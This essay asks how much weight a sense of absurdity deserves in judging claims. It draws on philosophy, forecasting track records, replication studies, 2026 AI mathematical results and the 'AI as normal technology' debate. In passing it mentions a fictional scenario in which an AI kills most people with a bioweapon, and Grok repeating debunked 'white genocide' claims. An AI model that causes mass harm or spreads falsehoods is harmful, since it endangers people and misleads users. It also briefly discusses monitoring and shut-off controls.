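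It is hard to have good grounds for an extremely low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

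Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. This makes the overall risk just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely reason would be that the report's argument was flawed.

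A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never get retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

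Ord and colleagues suggest estimating P(A) by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If the chances are 99%, 95% and 99%, the argument has about a 93% chance of being sound. Even simple mistakes can do great damage. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

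The formula applies when someone calls a claim absurd because science rules it out. The claim may be impossible if current theory is correct, which would make P(X | A) zero. But P(X) can still be above zero, because the theory, or the person's reading of it, may be wrong. A second argument against the claim helps if it is independent of the first, because both would have to fail for the claim to be true.

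The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A). In the example, if the chance of catastrophe were only one in a million when the argument is flawed, the overall risk would be about two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. Similarly, a flaw in one proof that a machine can't work gives little reason to expect it to work. People have to estimate P(X | not A) from what they would have thought without the argument, and felt absurdity can reasonably play a part in that.

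Ord and colleagues note that the correction also lowers very high estimates. Suppose a model gives a bizarre event a 99.99% chance. If there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and the event would then have a 1% chance, the overall probability is about 90%. For moderate estimates the correction is usually tiny, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%.

### Lewis and the incredulous stare

The philosopher David Lewis respected common sense but defended one of the strangest theories in modern philosophy. According to his *modal realism*, our universe is one of a vast number of worlds, unconnected in space, time or causation, and everything that could have happened here does happen in at least one of them. On this view, some worlds contain talking donkeys that are as real as the donkeys in ours (Bricker, 2014, *David Lewis*).

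Other philosophers at first responded with what became known as the incredulous stare. Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes it as a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps mixed with ridicule, without a substantive counterargument. Bricker reports that critics had supported their disbelief with arguments by the early 1980s.

Lewis thought a conflict with common sense counted seriously against a theory. Nolan, in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, quotes him as saying that a theory can't deserve belief if it disagrees with too much of what people thought before. His reason was that people have limited powers and would do badly if they threw out their beliefs and started again, not that common sense is infallible.

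He also thought philosophy had a poor record. To mock philosophers who would correct mathematicians, he listed some of philosophy's other supposed discoveries, such as that motion is impossible and that time is unreal. In terms of the flawed-argument formula, he was saying that P(A) is low when a philosophical argument attacks something as secure as mathematics.

Lewis accepted modal realism anyway because he thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It explains possibility and necessity in terms of what exists at various worlds. For example, "there could have been blue swans" means that some world contains blue swans. He argued that rival theories either failed to provide such benefits or had more serious drawbacks, though he didn't think the case was decisive.

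Bricker points out that this argument assumes that a simpler and more unified theory is more likely to be true. Lewis noted this assumption but never questioned it. Someone who rejects it can agree that Lewis's worlds are useful and still see no evidence that they exist. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *David Lewis on his approach to philosophy, on his education* (2024) was struck by how closely Lewis's remarks followed the common-sense tradition, and asked whether this was the same man who had defended modal realism.

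### Can common sense refute a theory?

Kelly gives common sense more power than Lewis did. He argues that people should use all their evidence, that anything they know is part of that evidence, and that they know there are tables. So they may conclude that a theory that denies there are tables is false, even if they can't find the mistake in the argument for it. The more credible a belief is, the less credible it is that an argument against it is sound.

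This follows from the rules of probability. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so an argument can't be more likely to be sound than its conclusion is to be true. Suppose a valid argument that tables don't exist has five independent premises, each of which seems 95% likely. The chance that all five are true is about 77%. Someone who gives the conclusion a 1% chance can't consistently accept that figure, so they must either doubt the premises more or start to doubt that tables exist. Kelly thinks we should usually doubt the premises.

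This can look like dogmatism, and Kelly uses two cases to show when it is. His family regularly receives letters addressed to a Frederick Jacobs, which would be evidence to a passer-by that Jacobs lives there. Kelly knows who lives in his house, so he is right to ignore the letters. In the second case, someone has tossed a coin often enough to know that it is fair, and then it lands heads many times in a row. Dismissing the run as misleading would be dogmatic, because after enough heads the person no longer knows that the coin is fair.

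Kelly's argument applies only to what people actually know. He accepts that a prejudice can feel exactly like knowledge, and that people overestimate what they know far more often than they underestimate it. His view therefore strongly supports rejecting the claim that there are no tables, but gives much less support for rejecting a claim because nothing like it has happened before.

Nolan doubts that any very interesting claim is so secure that people may dismiss every argument against it. He would give common sense significant weight but not the maximum, and he would give some parts more weight than others. For example, people should be more confident that cats exist than that extraterrestrials would seem weird to us, even if both count as common sense. This position seems the most reasonable, since a person can think the probability that tables exist is very close to 1 without treating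 their existence as beyond question.

### When every option is bizarre

Schwitzgebel replies to appeals to common sense by arguing that in some subjects every serious option violates it. He calls a view *bizarre* if most people without special training confidently believe it is false, and *crazy* if it is bizarre and the evidence doesn't compel anyone to accept it. His main example is the relation between mind and matter. The options are that everything is material, that people also have immaterial souls, that only minds exist, or that the truth is a compromise between these views or a rejection of the whole question.

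The first option has strange consequences when worked out in detail, though it may sound like common sense. If pain is a particular state of the brain, then a Martian with a different kind of body couldn't feel pain, even if it screamed. If pain is whatever plays a certain role between injury and behaviour, then a suitable arrangement of beer cans could be in pain. Some materialists avoid both results by making pain depend partly on what is normal for a creature's species, but then killing part of the species might relieve a survivor's pain without changing its body.

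The other options are also bizarre. Descartes, who believed in immaterial souls, concluded that animals have no more sensory experience than a clever machine. The idea that only minds exist is bizarre from the start. Denying that there is a real question about whether people are more than matter seems bizarre too. One of these options must be true, so something bizarre must be true, and a person can't reject any of them merely for being bizarre.

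Suppose that four options are equally likely and exactly one is true. If all four feel absurd and we divide the weight of each by three for that reason, each still has a 25% chance, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. If only three feel absurd, the fourth rises to 50%. That increase would be a mistake if the fourth seemed normal only because nobody had worked out its details.

Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends on his claim that every developed option is bizarre, which he infers from the history of philosophy and a few examples. He suggests that common sense contradicts itself on these questions, so no consistent theory could satisfy all of it. His later book, *The Weirdness of the World*, extends the claim to every approach to cosmology and consciousness. His reasoning would apply to forecasts only if every detailed view of the human future were also strange.

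It also doesn't make all bizarre views equally likely. Schwitzgebel still asks for compelling evidence before anyone believes something bizarre, and he allows people to favour some of the four options over others. He gives almost no credence to the theory that people have immaterial souls for exactly 17 minutes, starting on their eighteenth birthday. That theory is far stranger than its rivals and nothing supports it, so felt absurdity can still count against it.

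## How often do absurd-sounding claims turn out to be true?

How much weight a feeling of absurdity deserves depends on how often absurd-sounding claims turn out to be true, which only a track record can show. Yudkowsky wrote in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* that over the last few centuries the heuristic had done worse than "maximum entropy", because it led people to dismiss what actually happened as too absurd to consider. A maximum-entropy forecast is the most uncertain one possible, which for a yes-or-no question is 50%. He was therefore claiming that people who dismissed ideas as absurd would have done better to say they didn't know.

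### The case against Lee de Forest

His historical example is the fraud case against Lee de Forest, whose accusers called his promise to send speech across the Atlantic absurd. The authorities arrested de Forest in Palo Alto in March 1912 on a charge of misusing the mails to sell shares, according to the Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912). In October 1915, less than two years after the trial, AT&T transmitted speech from Arlington, Virginia, to listeners in Paris.

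But the case was mostly about money. In his opening speech, reported in The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913), the prosecutor said that the company's sales agent had sold shares for as much as $30 and passed on only $5 for each. He said the US Navy had tried the company's telephones on its ships, found them useless and dropped them, but the company kept telling the public that business was flourishing and paid 12% dividends from the sale of more shares. The government had summoned more than 100 witnesses and expected many to say that a few small dividends had tempted them to invest more, and that they had then lost everything.

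The court convicted three of the defendants and acquitted de Forest. His accusers were wrong about radio, but anyone who refused to buy the shares because the business seemed absurd made a good decision. The example is therefore evidence against using the heuristic to judge what technology can do, but some evidence for using it to decide whom to trust with money.

### Which cases do people remember?

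A commenter replied to Yudkowsky that ideas that looked absurd 100 years ago and then came true are a highly selected sample. Another commenter quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

Selective retelling can make absurd-sounding claims seem far more likely to be true than they are. Suppose that people once dismissed 1,000 claims as absurd and that 20 of them turned out to be true. Suppose also that histories of science include 18 of those 20, because they make good stories, but only five of the 980 false ones. In those histories, 18 of the 23 "absurd" claims, or 78%, are true, while the real figure is 2%.

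To avoid this, someone has to choose the claims before the results are known. The first commenter remembered reading a list of predictions made in 1900 for the century ahead, and that maybe half had been right or about as close as the language of 1900 allowed. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely to arrive by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

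We can't use these lists to estimate how often absurd-sounding claims turn out to be true. Kahn and Wiener wrote down what they thought likely, and the people who made predictions in 1900 presumably did the same. A fair test would need a list of ideas that people at the time had rated for absurdity, including ideas nobody wrote a book about. There seems to be no such list for long-range technology forecasts.

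### Scoring the verdict "absurd"

Even without the list, it is possible to work out how often absurd claims would have to come true for Yudkowsky to be right. The usual tool is the *logarithmic score*, which gives a forecaster penalty points according to the probability *p* that they had assigned to what actually happened:

penalty = log₂(1/*p*)

A forecaster gets one penalty point for giving the actual outcome a 50% probability, two for 25%, three for 12.5%, and one more for each further halving. Adding up the points ranks forecasters in the same order as multiplying their probabilities together.

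Someone who always says 50% gets exactly one point per claim, whatever happens. Someone who gives every absurd claim 1% gets only 0.0145 points when a claim is false, but 6.64 when it is true. If *q* is the share of absurd claims that come true, the two forecasters do equally well when:

6.64*q* + 0.0145(1 − *q*) = 1

This gives *q* ≈ 0.149. Calling claims absurd is worse than saying "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of them come true. The threshold is about 10% for someone who says 0.1% and about 5% for someone who says one in a million. The table shows the total penalty for 100 absurd-sounding claims. The last column is for a forecaster who knows in advance what share will come true and gives every claim that probability.

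| Claims that come true | Always says 1% | Always says 0.1% | Always says 50% | Says the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 10 | 100 | 8 |
| 5 in 100 | 35 | 50 | 100 | 29 |
| 10 in 100 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 47 |
| 15 in 100 | 101 | 150 | 100 | 61 |
| 20 in 100 | 134 | 199 | 100 | 72 |

If 10 of 100 claims come true, a forecaster who gave each claim a 1% chance scores much better than one who gave each 50%. But the first forecaster was still badly overconfident, because ten times as many claims came true as the forecast implied. Beating a 50% forecast is very easy when most of the claims are false. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster would care much more about whether its chance is 1% or 10% than about whether the forecast beat 50%.

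Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible on another reading. Questions about the future often have many possible answers, and maximum entropy then means spreading the probability evenly over all of them. Suppose there are 100 possible versions of life in 50 years, half of which sound absurd. An even spread gives each version 1%. Someone who trusts the heuristic might give each absurd version 0.1% and each ordinary one 1.9%. They do worse than the even spread if the chance that any of the absurd versions comes true is more than about 22%. Yudkowsky thinks the future is usually absurd, since the surface rules of life change so much over 50 years, so he would expect the heuristic to do worse than the even spread.

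Even if most absurd-sounding claims about the future are false, some may still come true. If 50 such claims each have an independent 5% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Someone who rejects all 50 will usually be right about each claim, but will probably be wrong to expect that none will come true.

### Surprising findings in psychology

Psychologists have a better sample than historians of technology because they have repeated whole sets of published experiments, chosen before they knew which would hold up. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. Nearly all the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did.

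More surprising findings were less likely to replicate (correlation −0.24). Roughly converted, this means that a finding one standard deviation more surprising than average would have had about a 24% chance of replicating, compared with 36% for an average one.

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of 27 studies and asked which had replicated. People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. Those who also learned how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time.

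If people are equally good at spotting successes and failures, 59% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 59/41, or about 1.4. A layperson's doubt should then lower the probability of a finding from 50% to 41%. People got this information from little more than a sense of whether the result sounded right, and it is useful, but it is far too weak to justify calling a finding absurd.

Both studies measured replication, which isn't quite the same as truth, since a true finding can fail to replicate through bad luck or because conditions have changed. The findings also came from journals that tend to favor surprising results, so more of the surprising ones were probably flukes. But most claims that reach the public have been selected in a similar way, so the result may apply fairly widely to claims about how people behave.

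### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers score the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

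One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Three other questions were about how well language models would do on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

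| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Total penalty (log score) | 9.0 | 15.0 |

Someone who answered 50% each time, in effect saying "I don't know", would have had four penalty points. Both groups did worse than that on these questions, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, and the superforecasters did much worse than the experts.

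These four questions don't support a general conclusion, though. They stand out from the other 34 partly because the results were so surprising, so they are another selected sample. They are also closely related. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have missed all four, so they are more like one large error than four separate ones. And nobody asked the forecasters whether a gold medal for a machine felt absurd, so some may have reached a low estimate by extrapolating carefully from the weak models of 2022.

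The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture sound like ordinary engineering, while a machine that beats gifted teenagers at mathematics sounded like science fiction. In both cases, how plausible the technology sounded was a misleading guide to its progress.

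Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Predicting that nothing strange would happen therefore worked well on most questions, but very badly on AI.

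The tournament results don't show whose view of the more distant future to trust, because people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various catastrophes were. Another test will come in 2030, when the answer to one question will depend on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

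### The conjectures that fell in 2026

Mathematicians and computer scientists often say which unproved statements they believe, so the AI results of 2026 can be compared with expert expectations more directly than usual. Several of the most striking results concern how hard computational problems are.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of switches can be set on or out to meet a set of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that every method needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, roughly as *n* log log *n* / √log *n*. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026)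 reports that the algorithm came with a proof that a computer can check, and that two researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), computer scientists who share a blog, published a note that Gasarch had written about two years earlier. The note described three conjectures as widely believed. One was ETH. Another said that no method can check whether three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero in substantially fewer than about *n*² steps. The third said that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³ steps. Gasarch believed all three, and by November AI had refuted them all. OpenAI proved another of his favourite assumptions, the unique games conjecture, so he gave himself one out of four.

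In the note, he explains that his main evidence for all three conjectures was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. He had the same evidence for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. But he was more persuaded by the fact that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in the huge class NP. He wished he had a similar theorem for the other three. Those three, which rested mainly on failed searches, turned out to be false, and P ≠ NP is still open.

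A failed search is weaker evidence once somebody with different abilities starts looking. The human searches still had some value. Anthropic's new method for the three-number problem takes about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps. If the formula is taken at face value, that saves about 1% of the work on a list of a million numbers. People had been right that no big improvement was easy to find, but they wrongly concluded that there was none at all. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, expects that the 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the methods people already use in practice.

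Some experts were less confident than Gasarch. In 2019 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published his own probabilities for a list of open conjectures, and Seto reproduces them in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. At least four of those conjectures have now been settled.

| Statement | Williams's probability | What happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH is true | 70% | OpenAI refuted it | 1.74 |
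| The strong version of ETH is true | 25% | It fell with ETH | 0.42 |
| Even lucky guesses can't greatly speed up proving that no setting works (NSETH) | 15% | It fell with ETH | 0.23 |
| Randomness gives extra power to programs with very little memory (L ≠ RL) | 5% | OpenAI proved that it doesn't | 0.07 |

Williams's total is 2.5, against 4 for someone who said 50% each time. The first three rows overlap, since refuting ETH also refutes the other two, so this is a very small sample. Williams was wrong about ETH but still did better than the 50% forecasts because he hadn't called its failure absurd. If he had given that outcome 1%, his total would have been 7.4.

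Seto, who studies algorithms for problems like 3-SAT, believed that the strong version of the hypothesis was false but admitted to having no real grounds for this beyond a feeling that it was somehow unbelievable. The feeling turned out to be right, even though the hypothesis had seemed more solid the more Seto worked on such problems.

### Being wrong about when

Experts also misjudged how soon AI would solve hard mathematical problems. In May 2026, Gasarch suggested that an earlier AI result might be a rare occurrence, but by August OpenAI had solved ten more problems. *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) recounts that on 1 September he told Fortnow he would write about AI and mathematics once an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. They agreed that this might not happen for a while. A week later, OpenAI announced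 its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Gasarch's forecasts for the unique games conjecture were first too early and then too late. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he recalls thinking in 2006 that somebody would prove it by 2011. In January 2026 he expected to wait another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came within months. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), he describes other results he had not expected to live to see. One concerns how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. When he heard that OpenAI had raised the lower bound from five to six, he assumed it had run a clever search for a bigger example, but it had found an entirely different approach.

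In 2022 Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were a long way from an AI that could take one of his papers, fill in the details of the proofs and check them. He now says he failed to imagine that within five years AI would be finding the proofs itself, and he has stopped trying to predict what it will prove next.

These examples are all successes, so working out how often such claims are true also requires counting the failures. For OpenAI's October 2026 release, which solved 372 major open problems, *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Suppose the share was 9%, and a sceptic had given each problem a 1% chance of being solved. The sceptic's penalty would be about 61 points per 100 problems, much better than the 100 points for saying 50% each time. But the sceptic would have underestimated the AI's success rate by a factor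 of nine and missed what Fortnow describes as possibly more progress in his field in a day than in the previous three decades.

Many bold predictions about AI have failed, and the people who dismissed them were right. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

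A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, almost 40 years after Simon and Newell predicted it. They were wrong that it would happen by 1968, but right that a machine could do it. People who call a forecast absurd often don't specify whether they doubt the date or think the event is impossible. In AI, doubts about dates have been right much more often than claims of impossibility, although in 2025 and 2026 even doubts about dates were often wrong.

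### Where surface plausibility has worked

Judging claims by surface plausibility works well where the underlying rules stay the same. Yudkowsky points out that, of the 20th-century events that would have seemed absurd in the 19th century, none he knew of violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already understood in 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version of the law, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. The correction is fair, but it hardly makes perpetual-motion machines more plausible, because the revised law still rules out getting energy from nothing.

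The absurdity heuristic also has some value for judging claims about ordinary human behaviour, as the replication studies show, probably because everyone has a lifetime's experience of other people. The evidence supports moderate doubt when such a claim sounds absurd. The heuristic may also be useful for judging offers that depend on trusting the seller, like de Forest's shares, though one trial is weak evidence.

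The absurdity heuristic has a much worse record on what a fast-changing technology will be able to do, and AI is the clearest example. People judge what sounds normal by what machines have done so far, and that standard can be out of date within a couple of years. The heuristic has been right about some AI claims, since OpenAI's system failed to solve most open problems and many deadlines passed without result. It has failed mainly when people used it to rule things out.

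In theoretical computer science, how often absurd-sounding claims turn out to be true depends on questions that are still open. Williams gave a 20% chance that P = NP, while a post on Computational Complexity (2018) put the chance close to zero. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) still advise readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon, even after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Gasarch has also suggested a replacement for the conjecture about three numbers, which is that no method takes fewer than about *n* to the power 1.5 steps. He expects it to stand at least until an AI finds a slightly faster method.

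## Does fluency favour the view of AI as a normal technology?

If strange claims about AI seem less believable because they are hard to process, ordinary-sounding ones may benefit from being easy to process. The normal-technology view is the obvious candidate. It holds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that its effects spread slowly and stay under human control. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

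### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be normal in their sense and still change a great deal. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. When they call AI normal, they are describing AI today, predicting its foreseeable future, and recommending that people treat it as a tool and keep control of it. They consider their prediction the median outcome and give no probabilities.

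The prediction depends on the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products from it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

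A technology that works can still take decades to bring large benefits. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

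They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power through measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that these measures would work, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals.

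Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the thesis. It argues that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to shape them however fast the technology improves. It adds that even an AI that improved its own design would face external limits. Whether this argument about causes is right does not depend on what the view is called.

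### The charge of familiarity

One objection to the view of AI as a normal technology is that it seems truer than its arguments justify because it is easy to process. The view compares AI to technologies like electricity. Readers already know roughly how electricity spread and what resulted, but nobody has seen a superintelligent machine. The phrase "AI as normal technology" is also short and memorable.

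The legal scholar Paul Ohm, a supporter of the view, reviewed the pair's work for Jotwell in June 2026. He called the label a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" and a "rhetorical shrink ray" for grandiose claims. He approves of it because he thinks the burden of proof belongs with people who predict something unprecedented. People have seen and survived a lot, he argues, so normality is the more reasonable bet. His argument defends familiarity as a prior and doesn't depend on the label being catchy.

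Two critics come close to saying that the normal-technology view benefits from being easy to process, though neither mentions processing fluency. One is the blogger oliviahelens, whose May 2026 reply to the essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes a "Lucretius problem", named after the Roman poet who wrote that a small river looks mighty to someone who has never seen a larger one. People judge how big a change can be by the biggest they have known, which is usually reasonable but would mislead them if AI brought a bigger change than any before it.

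The other is Ethan Zuckerman, who is deeply sympathetic to the view. But in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), he objects that the word "normal" implies AI behaves as understandably as earlier technologies. For about a day in May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered most questions, even unrelated ones, with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Programmers of Zuckerman's generation expected to make mistakes themselves, but could count on the computer to follow its instructions logically.

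In the experiments on repetition, familiarity barely increased belief in claims that people knew to be false, but had much more effect on claims they couldn't easily judge. Most readers can't easily judge whether AI will follow the same path as electricity, so hearing a slogan repeatedly could noticeably affect what they believe. The effect may be smaller for people who read a long essay, because the experiments used single sentences without arguments and an essay gives readers much more to go on.

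### Comfort is a different explanation

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also claims that the essay it criticises is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The author admits to sharing that wish.

The wish for comfort and the ease of processing an idea can have opposite effects on belief. The idea that AI will cure every disease within ten years is pleasant but has no precedent, so people should believe it if they want comfort and doubt it if unfamiliar ideas seem false. The idea that AI will put many office workers out of a job is unpleasant but resembles what machines did to other workers. If people readily accept the second idea and laugh at the first, comfort is a poor explanation for what they believe.

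The details of the normal-technology view aren't especially comforting either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring the sort of inequality that earlier technologies brought and to change almost everything people do at work, so someone who takes comfort from the view may be responding to its title.

### Does "normal" misname the view?

Some of the view's predictions would hardly seem normal to most people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI should do and supervising it. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan writes that everything will change for workers yet mostly stay the same. He adds that the internet's role in today's office work would have sounded crazy when the internet was new.

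In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that "normal" means mundane or predictable. They say "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they wanted to signal that they disagreed with people who treat AI as an exception. Ohm thinks the misunderstanding is constructive because the phrase accommodates people who disagree about a great deal.

That breadth makes it more plausible that fluency favours the view. A reader can find it easy to agree that AI is normal, taking this to mean that nothing much will happen, and so support an essay that predicts something else. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their view after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people were disappointed. They found this strange, since they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Some of their new supporters had apparently accepted the conclusion without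 the argument, although disappointment with one product is a different cause from ease of processing.

### Films and scenarios make catastrophe easy to imagine

Familiarity may also help the other side. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that everyone knows the story of an AI that escapes control and wipes out humanity, because science fiction has told it so often. Far more people have watched a fictional robot uprising than have read about the electrification of factories.

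Detailed scenarios give readers even more to picture. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, in which AI agents become better than people at almost everything within two years. As Zuckerman recounts, China and the United States enter an arms race, and in one of two endings an AI kills most people with a biological weapon and sends armed drones after the survivors.

A story like this can seem more likely as it gains detail, though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten details, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. *The Wild and Wacky Claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century*, an essay by a former research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies this warning to forecasts of an AI-driven transformation. Disaster itself could still be likely,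 because events could lead to it in many other ways.

The normal-technology view offers much less to imagine. When the *AI 2027* team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025, and they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. In the imagination experiments, picturing a future event several times made it seem more plausible if the event was emotional, but had little effect if it was neutral. If that applies here, picturing killer drones should increase their plausibility more than picturing a gradual change in office procedures would increase its plausibility.

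Popular statistics can reinforce the same impression. One widely shared chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a social network has little use until other people join, Netflix charged a subscription, and Spotify was invitation-only at first. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users. They think the chart spreads because the arrival of AI feels like a tsunami, and people are less sceptical of data that seem to confirm what they feel.

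But films could also make the danger *less* believable. Viewers learn the story of the rebellious machine as fiction, and may take its familiarity as a sign that somebody made it up. Similarly, people in the fake-news experiments were more likely to say that a statement had been used as fake news if repetition had made it familiar. The computer scientist Newport makes the association with fiction explicit in his title, *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

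Alarm also has emotional attractions. *The Wild and Wacky Claims* suggests that some young idealists accept dramatic forecasts because it is exciting to live at the most important time in history and flattering to be among the few who have noticed. This explanation, like the charge that people see AI as a normal technology because that view is comforting, has nothing to do with how easy the ideas are to process.

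None of these writers measures how much familiarity or emotion changes belief, so they can't tell us which side gains more. An experimenter could give everyone the same essay, titled "AI as normal technology" for half the readers and something duller for the rest. Half of each group would first watch a film about a murderous machine. Everyone would then estimate the chance of a few specific events, such as AI doing most of today's office work by 2040. Since all the readers would have seen the same arguments, any effect of the title or the film would come from presentation.

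### From attractive to false

Suppose a reader starts at even odds on the normal-technology view, then raises them to 2 to 1 after hearing that many sensible people hold it. She later learns that the view would be just as popular if it were false, because it is easy to grasp. Its popularity then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should return to even odds. Lowering the odds further, to 1 to 2, would treat the view's appeal as evidence against it, which would make sense only if false views of this kind were more likely to be appealing than true ones.

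Narayanan and Kapoor once explained away the other side's impression that AI was spreading unusually fast in the same way. They had the same impression, like everyone else, but at first dismissed it as a cognitive bias, since whatever change people are living through seems bigger than those they have already adapted to. In their guide, they say they were wrong. The bias might be a small part of it, but there is also a real difference. People came to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and more websites appeared, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and each person must decide immediately whether to use it. Even so, they still think adoption is slow.

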